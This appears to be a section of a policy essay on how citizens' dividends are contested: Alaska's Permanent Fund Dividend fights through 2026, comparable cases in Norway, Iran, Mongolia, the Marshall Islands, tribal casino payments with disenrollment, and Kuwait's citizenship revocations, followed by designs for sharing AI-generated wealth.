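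The next year, Walker cut the $1.362 billion transfer to $696 million with a line-item veto, which lets a governor reduce individual sums in a budget. Each resident received $1,022. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but they never voted on an override.

Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, so the transfer needed no yearly approval and the governor could not veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2017, holding that the amendment allows the state to earmark oil money going into the fund but not income coming out of it. Legislators must therefore approve each year's dividend, and the governor can veto it. Wielechowski told the Juneau Empire that both the governor and the legislature could now ignore the statute. The legislature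 had already done so by cutting the 2017 dividend, and the Alaska Department of Law pointed out that the ruling made that cut constitutional as well.

A governor can use the veto to cut the dividend but needs both chambers to raise it. Mike Dunleavy tried to raise it for years, first as a senator, when he introduced bills to repay the money that Walker had vetoed, about $1,030 per person. Sabbatini (2026) reports in *First the House budget had no PFD* that Dunleavy, as governor, proposed the full statutory dividend in all eight of his budgets and that legislators rejected it every time.

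### Dividends and services in one budget

Since July 2018, under a law passed that year, Alaska has withdrawn a percentage of the fund's market value each fiscal year and spent it on both dividends and public services. The state has no personal income tax or sales tax. The withdrawal supplies more than 60 percent of the state's general-purpose budget, and oil supplies about 30 percent, according to *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (Smith, 2026).

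Legislators now have to weigh every dividend against spending on schools, prisons and roads. Based on the amount budgeted for 2026, each additional $100 per person costs about $67 million. KMXT's *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula* (2026) estimates that half of the withdrawal would be roughly $2 billion, so the whole withdrawal is about $4 billion.

### The contest in 2026

The dividend changed size several times on its way through the 2026 legislature. The totals for the governor, the House and the final budget come from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *2026 Legislature* (2026):

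| Stage | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's budget | $2.37 billion | $3,600–3,800 |
| First House draft, February | $0 | $0 |
| House Finance Committee, April 1 | $2.47 billion | about $3,800 |
| Full House, April | $992 million | $1,500 |
| Senate and final budget, May | $674 million | $1,000 |

Nobody expected the February draft to become law. Andy Josephson, a chair of the House Finance Committee, said there would be a dividend and that starting from zero was more honest than suggesting a figure too early. The House had started from zero in five of the previous eight years, according to KMXT's *The Alaska House's draft budget has no PFD* (2026).

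In April the committee approved a full dividend by 6 votes to 5, but it was just as unlikely to be paid. About $1.5 billion of the money was to come from a savings account that legislators can tap only with three-quarters of the votes in each chamber. Another chair, Calvin Schrage, called the proposal "fairly disingenuous" because those votes did not exist. Members could therefore support a $3,800 check with little risk that the state would have to pay it.

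After four days of debate on amendments, the House settled on a $1,500 dividend and passed its budget 21–19. Senate leaders held out for $1,000. Bert Stedman, a co-chair of the Senate Finance Committee, said that schools were "literally falling apart" and that he would rather repair state buildings, according to KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*.

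By then, war in Iran had pushed the price of Alaskan oil from an average of $67 a barrel to over $100, which was expected to bring the state hundreds of millions of dollars. The final budget gave each resident another $200 as energy relief and put most of the windfall into schools, infrastructure and other programs (Miami Herald, *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*). The House approved it 21–19, while the Republican minority demanded larger checks. About $115 million of the school money depended on oil prices staying high. They did, and in September the state announced that schools would get it (Smith, 2026, *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*).

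The state began paying the $1,200 to nearly 600,000 people on October 1, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). In November, voters elected a Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, to succeed Dunleavy. *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that he won 50.8 percent of the vote to 28.1 percent for the Republican, Bernadette Wilson. He had supported dividends of $1,000 to $2,000 as a legislator and called that range a good starting point. Democrats gained across the country that day over the cost of living and the war, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the dividend.

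### What the fight costs

The dispute moves money, uses up resources and may lead to worse policy. The first is easy to measure. The final dividend cost about $1.7 billion less than the one in Governor Dunleavy's budget. This was a transfer rather than a loss, because some of the money went to public services and much of it stayed in savings for later residents. But it was a very large transfer for a program with a formula. Politicians redirected 72 percent of the money that Dunleavy had budgeted under the statute, while politics moved payments by 5 to 30 percent in Brazil, Ghana and India.

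Evidence of the resources spent fighting over the dividend is plentiful but scattered. The Office of the Alaska Governor complains in *Governor Dunleavy Introduces Fiscal Plan Legislation* (2026) that the dividend debate has "consumed" each session. The 2025 budget stalled for a while because House members lacked the votes to reduce the dividend. The lawsuit over Walker's veto went through two courts. In 2021, an eight-member working group spent the summer on the state's finances ahead of a special session, according to Alaska Public Media's *Ahead of special session, Alaska lawmakers consider phasing in PFD changes* (2021). Candidates also campaign on the dividend. In *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*, Persily (2026) lists the "dividend-promising political candidate" among the things that return every election summer.

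The state's budget documents and the news coverage of the 2026 session give no figure for these costs, but even a high guess suggests they are small. Suppose ten staff members, lobbyists and officials work on the dividend for each of the 60 legislators, and all 660 people spend half of the four-month session on it. If a year of each person's time is worth $150,000, the total is $16.5 million, or about 1 percent of the $1.7 billion at stake. A dissipation rate of 10 percent would require spending about $170 million a year, or $250 for every recipient. Campaigns and lawsuits add to the total but are unlikely to raise it that far.

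Free riding among residents would explain such a low rate. Politicians seem to do most of the fighting over the dividend, because a promise of $3,800 can win a candidate votes even if it's never kept. The low rate might not hold in a post-labor society, though. Most working-age Alaskans can earn a living without the dividend. If people depended on it for food and rent, a cut of almost three-quarters would be a disaster, and many more would fight over it.

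Worse policy could do more harm than the fight itself, but that harm is harder to trace to the dividend. Legislators set the dividend in the operating budget, which is usually one of the last bills to pass before the session ends in May. In April 2026, school districts were already deciding on closures and layoffs without knowing how much money they would get. Legislators gave schools a one-time sum partly because Dunleavy had repeatedly vetoed lasting increases. An investigation by ProPublica, KYUK and NPR found that the state had badly underfunded school maintenance. Competition from the dividend may have contributed to these problems, but a legislature without a dividend could also have neglected its schools. DeLena Johnson, the Republican leader in the House, argues by contrast that without a dividend in the budget, legislators have less reason to control spending and will drain the state's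 savings.

### Who loses when the dividend shrinks

Economists told legislators in 2026 that cutting the dividend to close a deficit works like a regressive tax, which takes a larger fraction of income from poor people than from rich people. A cut of $1,000 per person costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 percent of a $40,000 income but 1 percent of a $400,000 income. A flat income tax would take the same percentage from both families.

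A sales tax would also spread the burden differently, partly because visitors would pay some of it. In January 2026, Dunleavy proposed a seasonal sales tax of 4 percent in summer and 2 percent in winter. It would have raised $735 million to $815 million a year, more than the 2026 dividend cost the state. *The Weekly Top 3* (2026), a podcast by Alaskans for Sustainable Budgets, which campaigns for the dividend, concluded that the tax would leave the median household with more money than dividend cuts would in virtually every legislative district.

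Gary Stevens, the president of the Senate, replied to critics of the small dividend that the fund already gives Alaskans something like a second dividend by paying for services that would otherwise require a tax. Alaskans do receive this benefit, but it is worth most to those who would have paid the most tax. Dividend cuts are therefore worse for poor families than taxes that would pay for the same services. But poor families do benefit if the money goes to their children's schools, so the cuts are not necessarily worse for them than losing the services.

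### Would a constitutional formula have lasted?

Supporters of the dividend blame its decline on the lack of constitutional protection. Two other state rules are harder to change, and both worked as intended. Legislators still cannot spend the principal, and the three-quarters requirement kept them from spending half of the savings account on a single year's dividend. The dividend formula was set only by statute, and politicians abandoned it as soon as it became expensive to keep.

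The dividend may instead have survived because politicians could shrink it. If the formula had been in the constitution in 2016, the state would have had to pay out $1.362 billion during a budget crisis. In 2026, the full dividend would have taken about 59 percent of the fund's $4 billion withdrawal, leaving $1.6 billion for services instead of $3.3 billion. Voters facing new taxes or closed schools might have repealed the whole program. Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed ending it in exchange for a final payment of $10,000 per person (Stone 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). By August he appears to have been campaigning on paying a dividend (Stone 2026, *Former Alaska Gov. Bill Walker wants to boost development, stabilize finances*).

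A dividend can also survive but lose most of its value. The $1,000 paid in 2025 was the smallest dividend ever after adjusting for inflation. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought about three times as much. The 2026 dividend would have been even smaller than the 2025 one without the energy relief.

The old formula would have been a poor one to entrench. Kreiss-Tomkins explained in Alaska Public Media's *Why Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins thinks he can win the Alaska governor's race* (2026) that legislators wrote it when the fund held only bonds, which earn a steady income. The fund now also owns stocks, private equity and real estate, so its yearly income varies widely, and so does the formula's result. He would replace the formula with a share of the yearly withdrawal. Such a dividend would fall if the fund lost value, but legislators could not cut it just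 because they wanted the money.

Dunleavy proposed a constitutional amendment of this kind in January 2026. It would have split the withdrawal equally between dividends and services, capped it at 5 percent of the fund's value, and merged the principal with the earnings reserve. The governor's office expected the first dividend under the new rule to be about $3,600 in 2028. Legislators rejected the wider plan, which included the sales tax and a strict spending limit, as unrealistic.

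A looser amendment would require legislators to follow whatever formula is in state law. A House committee drafted one in 2022, based on a measure sponsored by Kreiss-Tomkins, according to *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026). A majority could still change the formula, but it would have to pass a new law openly rather than ignore the old one in the yearly budget. This would address what went wrong after 2016, though a determined legislature could rewrite the formula every year, as Ghana's parliament has done with its own.

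Any amendment needs two-thirds of each chamber (27 of 40 representatives and 14 of 20 senators), followed by a public vote. In a House that splits 21–19 over the dividend, either side can block it. The stakes are also much higher than in a yearly budget, because a permanent claim to one percentage point of the withdrawal, or $40 million a year, is worth $800 million at a discount rate of 5 percent. The 2021 working group, whose members ranged from the left to the far right of the legislature, agreed to work toward an equal split as part of a package with new revenue and spending limits. The legislature has not adopted the package.

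Keithley, who favors a constitutional dividend, calculates that an equal split would pay about 29 percent less than the old formula from 2028 to 2036. But it would have paid roughly three times what legislators chose to pay in 2026. An amendment would need to reserve only about 17 percent of the withdrawal for the dividend to keep it at its present size.

As of early December 2026, the governor-elect plans to seek an amendment that protects the fund from overspending. The amendment could do this without guaranteeing a dividend. The legislature's paper on the subject describes the size of the dividend as a separate decision. In 2025, a Senate committee heard a proposal to limit withdrawals but did not advance it. Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a broader compromise that includes a new formula and new revenue. If the amendment covers only withdrawals,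 dividends and services will compete for a firmly limited and possibly smaller sum, and legislators will still set the dividend every spring.

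## Other national and tribal dividends, and disputes over who belongs

Alaska's politicians shrank the dividend but kept the shares equal. Other governments have limited what they spend from a public fund, let inflation reduce the value of a cash payment, outbid each other with promises of cash, or reduced the number of people who qualify. These cases differ in many ways besides their rules, and people tend to write about them because something went unusually well or badly. They can show that a problem is possible and how it arises, but not how often it would arise elsewhere.

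### Norway's limit without a dividend

Norway's oil fund held about 20 trillion kroner, or $2 trillion, at the end of 2025, and the country has 5.6 million people. The fund pays them no dividend, and its money goes into the national budget instead. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline that limits withdrawals over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, which they estimated at 4 percent until 2017 and at 3 percent since then. Three percent of 20 trillion kroner is about $10,700 per person, roughly nine times what Alaska paid each resident in 2026. Norwegians receive it as hospitals, schools and pensions, and their political parties argue over how to divide it.

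The guideline is a political agreement, so a majority in parliament could exceed it at any time. The right-wing Progress Party had long campaigned to spend more of the oil money, but one of its politicians was finance minister when the government lowered the limit to 3 percent. Spending rose above the limit in 2020, during the pandemic, then returned to it, and the 2026 budget stayed slightly below it.

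This norm has not faced the test that Alaska's formula failed. It is easy for politicians to keep because it lets them spend more almost every year. At the end of 2001, the fund held about 600 billion kroner, and 4 percent of that was 24 billion. Three percent of today's fund is 600 billion, or 25 times as much before adjusting for inflation.

### How inflation cut Iran's payment

In December 2010, Iran sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread, which it had long subsidized, and began paying people 455,000 rials a month each, then worth about $45. Officials had planned to pay only poorer households, but many people objected to how the state had ranked their incomes, and the government ended up paying nearly everyone who applied, more than 70 million people. The law reserved half of the revenue from the higher prices for households, but the payments soon cost more than the higher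 prices brought in.

The law did not tie the payment to prices. At 30 percent inflation, a rate Iran has often exceeded, a fixed sum loses half its value in less than three years and 93 percent in ten. By 2025, a dollar cost more than a million rials on the open market, so the original payment was worth less than 50 cents.

Iran's government could cut the payment by doing nothing, whereas Alaska's legislators had to vote on every cut. Iran's treasury gained most of what recipients lost, and hardly anyone spent resources fighting over the money.

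Later governments added payments as they ended other subsidies. In 2022, the state stopped selling cheap foreign currency to most food importers and paid about nine-tenths of the population 3 to 4 million rials per person each month. In January 2026, during protests over the collapse of the rial, it announced a monthly credit of 10 million rials per person for basic goods, worth about $7, as it ended more of these sales. These payments can lose their value, as the first one did.

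### Mongolia's election promises

Before Mongolia's 2008 election, the Democratic Party promised every citizen 1 million tugriks from future mining revenue. Its main rival then promised 1.5 million, about $1,300, or more than half of annual output per person. The two parties governed together after the election and set up a Human Development Fund to keep the promise. By 2011, the fund was paying each citizen 21,000 tugriks a month, about $17. At that rate, paying each citizen 1.5 million would have taken six years. The state raised some of the money by taking advance payments for coal it had not yet mined, and it ended the universal payments in 2012.

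In Myerson's model, candidates divide a fixed budget and win votes by offering some people more than others. Mongolia's parties each offered equal payments to everyone but still competed over the size of the payments, because neither had to show that the money existed.

A 2024 law tries to make such bidding harder by dividing mining income among three funds. One saves for later generations, another pays for development projects, and the third puts money into individual accounts that citizens can use for housing, health care and education. Parties can no longer simply hand the money out before an election, but a majority could change the law. Before the next parliamentary election, due in 2028, a party could promise to let people withdraw their savings as cash.

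### A new basic income in the Marshall Islands

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country with 42,418 people in its 2021 census, began paying a basic income called ENRA in November 2025. A trust fund set up under the country's agreement with the United States provides the money. According to *Beyond Cash* (Nematova and Ryu, 2026), the program pays eligible citizens about $200 every three months, whatever they earn. It does not cover all residents, although some descriptions suggest it does.

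More than 33,000 citizens registered before the first payment, and 40,714 people received $215.85 each in August 2026. Those payments totaled $8.8 million for the quarter, about a third more than the $6.6 million that 33,000 payments of $200 would have cost. If the total had been fixed at $6.6 million, the additional recipients would have reduced each payment to about $162.

The program is too new to have much of a political record, but a dispute over whether emigrants should qualify is likely. The population fell by a fifth between 2011 and 2021, largely because people moved abroad, often to the United States. Emigrants may feel they have as good a claim to the fund as those who stayed, but each one who qualified would make the program more expensive.

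### What the others gain when someone is excluded

If a fund divides a fixed sum equally and a fraction f of its members lose their membership, everyone else's share grows by f/(1 − f). The table compares that gain with what each excluded person loses:

| Members excluded | Rise in each remaining share | Loss per excluded person for each $1 that a remaining member gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | $99 |
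| 1 in 10 | 11% | $9 |
| 1 in 6 | 20% | $5 |
| 1 in 3 | 50% | $2 |
| 1 in 2 | 100% | $1 |

In the lottery model with free riding and r equal to 1, a threatened tenth of the members would keep their places nine times in ten because of these unequal stakes. Both sides together would spend only a tenth of one person's share. But the model assumes the two sides compete under the same rules, and the other members may control the vote, the membership records and the courts.

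Under simple majority rule, members still have an incentive to expel others after the first expulsion. Suppose 1,000 people share $1 million, so each gets $1,000. A majority of 501 can expel the other 499 and raise its members' shares to $1,996. Then 251 of those 501 can expel the other 250 and get $3,984 each. Anyone who expects the second vote has good reason to oppose the first, which may be why expulsions usually target people whose ancestry or paperwork sets them apart.

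An equal-treatment rule of the kind Buchanan proposed protects members from each other, but it doesn't determine who is a member. This gap would be a worse problem in a post-labor society. If each person receives $20,000 a year, a newcomer who pays $20,000 in tax on wages costs the others nothing, but a newcomer whose labor nobody needs may add little to the pool and still take a full share. The same is true of every child, though few societies would consider excluding their own children.

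### Casino money and tribal membership

The United States recognizes 574 Indian tribes, which have their own governments and decide who belongs. Many opened casinos after a 1987 Supreme Court ruling and the Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988 cleared the way. The act allows tribes to use the profits only for certain purposes, such as government programs and members' general welfare. Some tribes divide part of the money equally among their members as per capita payments.

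Payments vary widely between tribes. At the Pala reservation in southern California, each member received about $150,000 a year, according to Tulalip News' *Tribal Membership Revocations*. *When a Citizens' Dividend Sets Off Citizenship Disputes* reports that payments at the Saginaw Chippewa tribe in Michigan peaked at $100,000, while those at the Grand Ronde tribes in Oregon fell from about $5,000 to just over $3,000.

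Crepelle, Mahdavi and Parker (2022), in *Effects of per capita payments on governance*, note that equal payments leave politicians less room to reward their friends, but also give members a direct interest in the casino's profits. They found that among more than 200 tribal casinos, those whose tribes made per capita payments were open 17 to 29 percent longer than the others between February 2020 and February 2022, when the pandemic made opening dangerous.

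Tribes chose whether to make the payments, so some other difference between them could explain part of this gap. The study controls for casino size and for local incomes and populations, and the tribes had made their choice at least 13 years before the pandemic. The result suggests that equal dividends can affect policy even if no recipient lobbies, because leaders expect voters to notice a smaller check. Welfare is then lost through the policy itself, in this case through more exposure to disease.

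Since the 1990s, many tribes have also removed members, a practice called disenrollment. *Dismembered* (Wilkins and Wilkins, 2017) counts nearly 80 tribes in at least 20 states that have expelled people or otherwise ended their rights. In MPR News' *For Native Americans, losing tribal membership tests identity* (2014), the political scientist David Wilkins estimates that tribes had expelled as many as 8,000 people over two decades. That is about 0.4 percent of the roughly two million people enrolled in tribes, but the losses were heavily concentrated. Wilkins's earlier article, *Tribal disenrollments are a growing problem*, reports that the Chukchansi of California had removed more than 1,000 people, over half the tribe.

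### Is money the motive?

The timing of some expulsions suggests a financial motive. At Pala, casino revenue fell in 2012 and the tribe cut members' payments by $500 a month, or about 4 percent of $150,000 a year. An old dispute over ancestry then resumed, and the tribe disenrolled a sixth of its members. If total payments stayed the same, that would raise each remaining member's share by 20 percent, about five times the cut. The Saginaw Chippewa also tried to remove hundreds of people after gambling profits declined.

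The best statistical evidence comes from the economist Anna Malinovskaya. She used geography, such as a reservation's distance from a city or an interstate highway, to predict which tribes would run a casino, because tribes that open casinos may already differ from the rest in ways that could distort a simple comparison. Location affects a casino's prospects but should not otherwise affect whether a tribe expels people. She found that gaming makes disenrollment much more likely, by 30 percent according to the headline of Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship Shows Tribes with Gaming Operations are 30% More Likely to Disenroll Members* (2021).

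Malinovskaya could not test the payments themselves, because she found no similar way to predict which tribes would make them. Her geographic measures also predicted gaming too weakly across the full sample of 327 tribes. A casino makes both membership and a seat on the tribal council more valuable, so leaders might expel opponents to keep control of the business, even in a tribe that pays its members nothing.

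The Chukchansi case fits that explanation at least as well. *Disenrollment as Citizenship Revocation* (Crawford, 2025) describes how the tribe's council and enrollment committee removed 60 to 70 members just before a 2022 council election, although the tribe's own lawyer had written that they should remain members under "the plain language" of its constitution. The tribe began removing people in 1992, about a decade before its large casino opened, so casino payments cannot have started the practice, though the hope of a casino might have.

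At Grand Ronde, money explains the pressure on membership better than it explains the expulsions. After the casino opened in 1995, membership grew from about 3,400 to more than 5,000, and the tribe tightened its requirements twice. If the pool had stayed fixed, that growth alone would have reduced a $5,000 payment to $3,400, which accounts for most of the actual fall. But when the tribe later disenrolled 66 people, each remaining member stood to gain only about $40 a year. Members seem unlikely to have wanted the expulsions for that amount, and the tribe's chairman told MPR News that he had to uphold the membership rules in its constitution.

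A person facing expulsion from a tribe can have a great deal to lose. In 2014, a former chairwoman of the Cedarville Rancheria, a tiny Californian tribe, killed four people when the tribe was about to evict her. Galanda (2020) reports in *The forgotten plight of the disenrolled in Indian Country* that the former chairwoman also faced disenrollment and the loss of $80,000 a year in payments.

Many tribes pay dividends without such conflict. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has made payments since the 1990s, at first about $4,000 a year, and has had no mass expulsion like those at Pala or among the Chukchansi. The epidemiologist Jane Costello found that the payments seemed to help families and that young people committed fewer minor crimes. Galanda Broadman's *Tribal Per Capitas, Disenrollment & Academia* (2014), which cites her research, blames per capita payments for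 disenrollment but acknowledges that no data show how large they must be to cause it. Grand Ronde expelled people although its payments were similar in size to the Eastern Band's, so the amount alone can't explain the difference between the two tribes.

About 14 percent of recognized tribes appear in counts of disenrollment, including some that banished people or refused to enroll them. Money probably makes membership disputes more frequent and more bitter. But most tribes have avoided mass expulsions, so an equal dividend does not make expulsions inevitable.

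### Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship

Kuwait shares its oil income mainly through benefits and jobs. Its citizens, about a third of the population, can get free health care and education, government jobs, subsidized housing and utilities, interest-free marriage loans and monthly food rations, according to The National's *Foreign-born women stripped of Kuwaiti citizenship to retain benefits, ministry says* (2025). Welfare and the public sector take up 80 percent of the state budget, Middle East Transparent reports. In a policy brief, Langworthy (2025) calls these benefits "citizenship rents" and notes that they partly separate people's incomes from their work. The benefits are shared unequally, since payments for marriage, housing and children go mostly to male heads of household.

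In March 2024, Kuwait's government began withdrawing citizenship on a larger scale than ever before. The interior minister put the number at close to 50,000 in August 2025, and the government stopped regularly publishing totals the next month. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* reports that an independent group tracking official decrees had counted 71,059 cases by April 15, 2026, or 4.6 percent of all citizens. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that the total could reach 250,000 to 300,000 with dependents, or up to about one citizen in five.

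The campaign continued in June 2026, when Kuwait withdrew citizenship from 2,192 people and their dependents in a single batch (Arab Times, *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals*, 2026). In October it withdrew citizenship from another 415 people, including a billionaire (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026). Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported 33 more revocations on December 6.

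Kuwait's government says it is correcting fraud and enforcing a ban on dual nationality. Some fraud certainly happened. A source told New Lines Magazine about a stateless shepherd who gave an official three sheep and received another man's citizenship file with the shepherd's photograph on it. Officials also insist that citizenship rests on "loyalty and belonging, not personal benefits and gains", as quoted in IMI Daily's *Kuwait Committee to Revoke Another 5,800 Citizenships*.

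But most of the people affected had become citizens legally, according to New Lines Magazine. The largest group was foreign-born women who had married Kuwaitis, 31,703 of whom lost their citizenship in about two months from December 2024. The state also revoked the citizenship of some people it had naturalized for exceptional service, including well-known artists.

Some observers see a financial motive for revoking citizenship in Kuwait. bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) argues that years of deficits, made worse by the war in Iran, have led the authorities to reduce the number of people entitled to benefits. In Jadaliyya's *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, the scholar Claire Beaugrand suggests that the government probably expected to save on salaries and pensions. She notes that officials publicized the large sums they had recovered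 in some cases. People who lose citizenship for fraud must repay the benefits they received.

The treatment of the wives counts against this explanation. The ministry of social affairs promised that the wives would keep all benefits and services if they complied with the process. They make up about 45 percent of the 71,059 cases, so if the government keeps that promise, it saves little on nearly half of the people it has removed. The government has not always kept the promise, however. One man told AFP that the state had suspended his wife's pension for more than six months, according to The New Arab's *'Stateless overnight'*.

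Even women who keep their benefits lose their political rights, which fits a political motive better. The emir dissolved parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution. The analyst Giorgio Cafiero told AFP that the leadership may want a smaller, more manageable electorate. In July 2026, the state withdrew citizenship from five exiled activists, according to GCHR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026). The next month, a decree barred all remaining naturalized citizens from voting, though parliament is still suspended and no election is scheduled (IMI Daily, *Kuwait Bars All Naturalized Citizens From Voting or Holding Parliamentary Office*).

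Kuwaiti rulers have also expanded membership when that suited them. In the 1960s and 1970s, a member of the ruling family who hoped to become crown prince had large numbers of Bedouins registered as full citizens to build a loyal bloc in parliament. Bedouins rose from 21 percent of voters in 1963 to 45 percent in 1975. Someone who cared only about the size of each share would not have added these citizens, but members vote as well as receive payments, and politicians may care more about the votes.

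The campaign uses up resources too. The authorities opened a hotline for citizens to inform on each other and use DNA tests to check family ties. According to The New Arab's *UN rights office 'concerned' as Kuwaitis lose citizenship*, more than 14,000 people had appealed to a grievance committee. Officials must also decide what each group of former citizens may own, study and claim. Nobody has added up the resources used, but the harm to people who lose their nationality, bank accounts and pensions is surely greater. Others now fear losing theirs. A young man whose family had broken no rules told New Lines Magazine that he could wake up one day and no longer be Kuwaiti.

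### Who can reverse an expulsion

In the United States, disenrolled people can rarely get help from federal courts. A 1968 law requires tribes to give everyone under their authority equal protection, but in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the Supreme Court held that people generally cannot sue in federal court to enforce it. Julia Martinez had challenged a rule that denied membership to the children of some female members, including hers. The court wanted to protect the tribes' right to govern themselves, which is a serious reason given how long the federal government had tried to destroy that right.

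The ruling came a decade before the casino law. A federal appeals court has since linked the spread of membership disputes to "the advent of Indian gaming" and the distribution of its revenue, as quoted in Turtle Talk's *Gabe Galanda on NIGC Per Capita "Deregulation" and Disenrollment*. Galanda, a lawyer and critic of disenrollment, argues there that the federal gaming commission could act against tribes that misuse the payments but has refused to.

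Tribal courts can protect members if they are independent enough. In 2016, Grand Ronde's own court of appeals reversed the disenrollment of the 66 people. The chairman called the ruling a "huge infringement" on the tribe's sovereignty.

Kuwait has moved in the opposite direction. After the 2016 election, some members of parliament proposed letting judges withdraw citizenship. The Group of 80, a pressure group whose members came from families settled in Kuwait before 1920, helped defeat the plan. Arab Times' *Revised law redefines who qualifies as Kuwaiti citizen* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the law has treated decisions about nationality as acts of sovereignty that no court can review. In July, the government also stopped naturalizing people on the basis of residence or at its own discretion, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing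 human rights concerns* (2026).

A fund could also reduce the reward for excluding people by letting those who lose their membership keep their payments for life. The other members would then gain no money by expelling them. Kuwait has promised the naturalized wives something close to this, but the promise is a government policy that they cannot enforce in court. The interior minister has said they will get their privileges back only if their "security file is clean".

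## Proposals for sharing AI wealth and what each leaves open to contest

Most proposals for sharing income from AI would pay people out of taxes, have the state own part of the companies, or give each person shares. Trammell and Ho rank these designs by how much control they give citizens over capital itself, rather than over the income it earns. Under a basic income, citizens control capital only by electing politicians who can tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's votes and dividends, which the state keeps even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives those votes and dividends to individuals.

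| | Basic income from yearly taxes | Sovereign fund with dividends | Universal basic capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the amount? | Legislators | Investment returns and a payout rule | Returns on each person's holding |
| Who can change it? | A majority | A majority, unless a constitution protects the payout | Company boards and legislators, indirectly |
| Who controls the assets? | Private owners | Managers appointed by politicians | Citizens, or funds that vote for them |
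| Who is eligible? | Anyone the law names | Anyone the law names | Anyone who was given a holding |
| What could a lobbyist win? | A tax exemption or slower increases | An investment, a board seat or part of the payout | Cheap shares for insiders or a tax on dividends |

The ranking is only approximate. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund voting one large block of shares could influence companies more than millions of small shareholders could.

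People could also use a basic income to buy shares themselves. Trammell and Ho give three reasons a government might still provide capital directly: people may save too little, a large fund can invest more cheaply, and widespread ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few. The last reason involves free riding, because a person who buys shares pays the full cost of a protection that mostly benefits others.

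### A basic income and its index

Taxes can redistribute the income from machines without changing who owns them. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, a 100 percent tax on capital income, shared equally, would equalize incomes in a fully automated economy, but a small group would still own the capital. They suspect that these owners would behave worse than under universal basic capital, since they could gain by evading the tax, understating their capital's value or moving it abroad.

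Growiec and colleagues also expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than capital income. Suppose a 40 percent tax on $50 billion of capital income pays a million people $20,000 each. Capital income grows 10 percent a year, but owners persuade legislators to raise the payment by only 8 percent a year. In the first year, each recipient gets $400 less than if the payment had kept pace, which saves the owners $400 million. After 20 years, the payment has risen to about $93,000, but the tax needed to fund it has fallen from 40 percent of capital income to 28 percent. Recipients might not notice their shrinking share, because their payment went up every year.

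A tax on AI services, sometimes called a token tax, could raise a lot of revenue at first, but Growiec and colleagues expect AI software's share of income to approach zero once hardware becomes the bottleneck. A basic income tied to that tax would then shrink relative to the economy even if the law stayed the same. Owners of data centers and robots would therefore have a reason to support a token tax over a tax on hardware.

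Governments could also auction permits to produce robots and computing power. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Growiec and colleagues discuss, countries cap the production of both and pay the auction revenue to citizens. Auctions avoid much of the waste that Krueger described in India and Turkey, because the public receives what companies bid. Companies could still lobby over the size of the cap, and those that already had permits would profit from a tighter one.

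### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a sovereign fund that would own half of every large AI company in the United States. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require these companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. It would have to do this for each class of shares, so its owners could not keep all the votes by giving the fund only non-voting stock.

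The U.S. Senate bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs. Congress would have to pass a law to spend the money and could divide it between direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. The bill does not set a minimum payment, require equal shares, or define who would receive payments. Alaska's legislators have similar freedom over the size of the dividend. The bill cites Alaska as a precedent and lists its recent dividends, which fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

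The payments would be small at current valuations. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in its March funding round, so half of the company would be worth $426 billion. An annual payout of 5 percent would be $21.3 billion, or about $63 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Paying everyone $20,000 a year at the same rate would take a fund of $136 trillion, equal to a half stake in companies worth $272 trillion.

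Raising the cash for payouts could be difficult. Under the bill, payouts must not require the fund to sell its shares, but fast-growing companies often pay no dividends. The payout would also follow the stock market closely, because the bill averages the fund's value over only one year. If AI shares lost half their value and did not recover, the authorized amount would soon halve too.

### Who would run the fund

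Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose them from lists, and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats, including the chair, and the speaker of the House would supply the lists for the other three. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Because the Senate majority leader would decide who could be considered for most of the seats, AI companies, unions and investors would have a strong reason to lobby that person.

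The U.S. Senate bill protects the commissioners from some kinds of pressure. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. They could not have worked for a covered company in the two years before their appointment, and they could not take a job with one for five years after leaving. The commission would publish its votes at least every quarter and could not use the fund to rescue a failing company.

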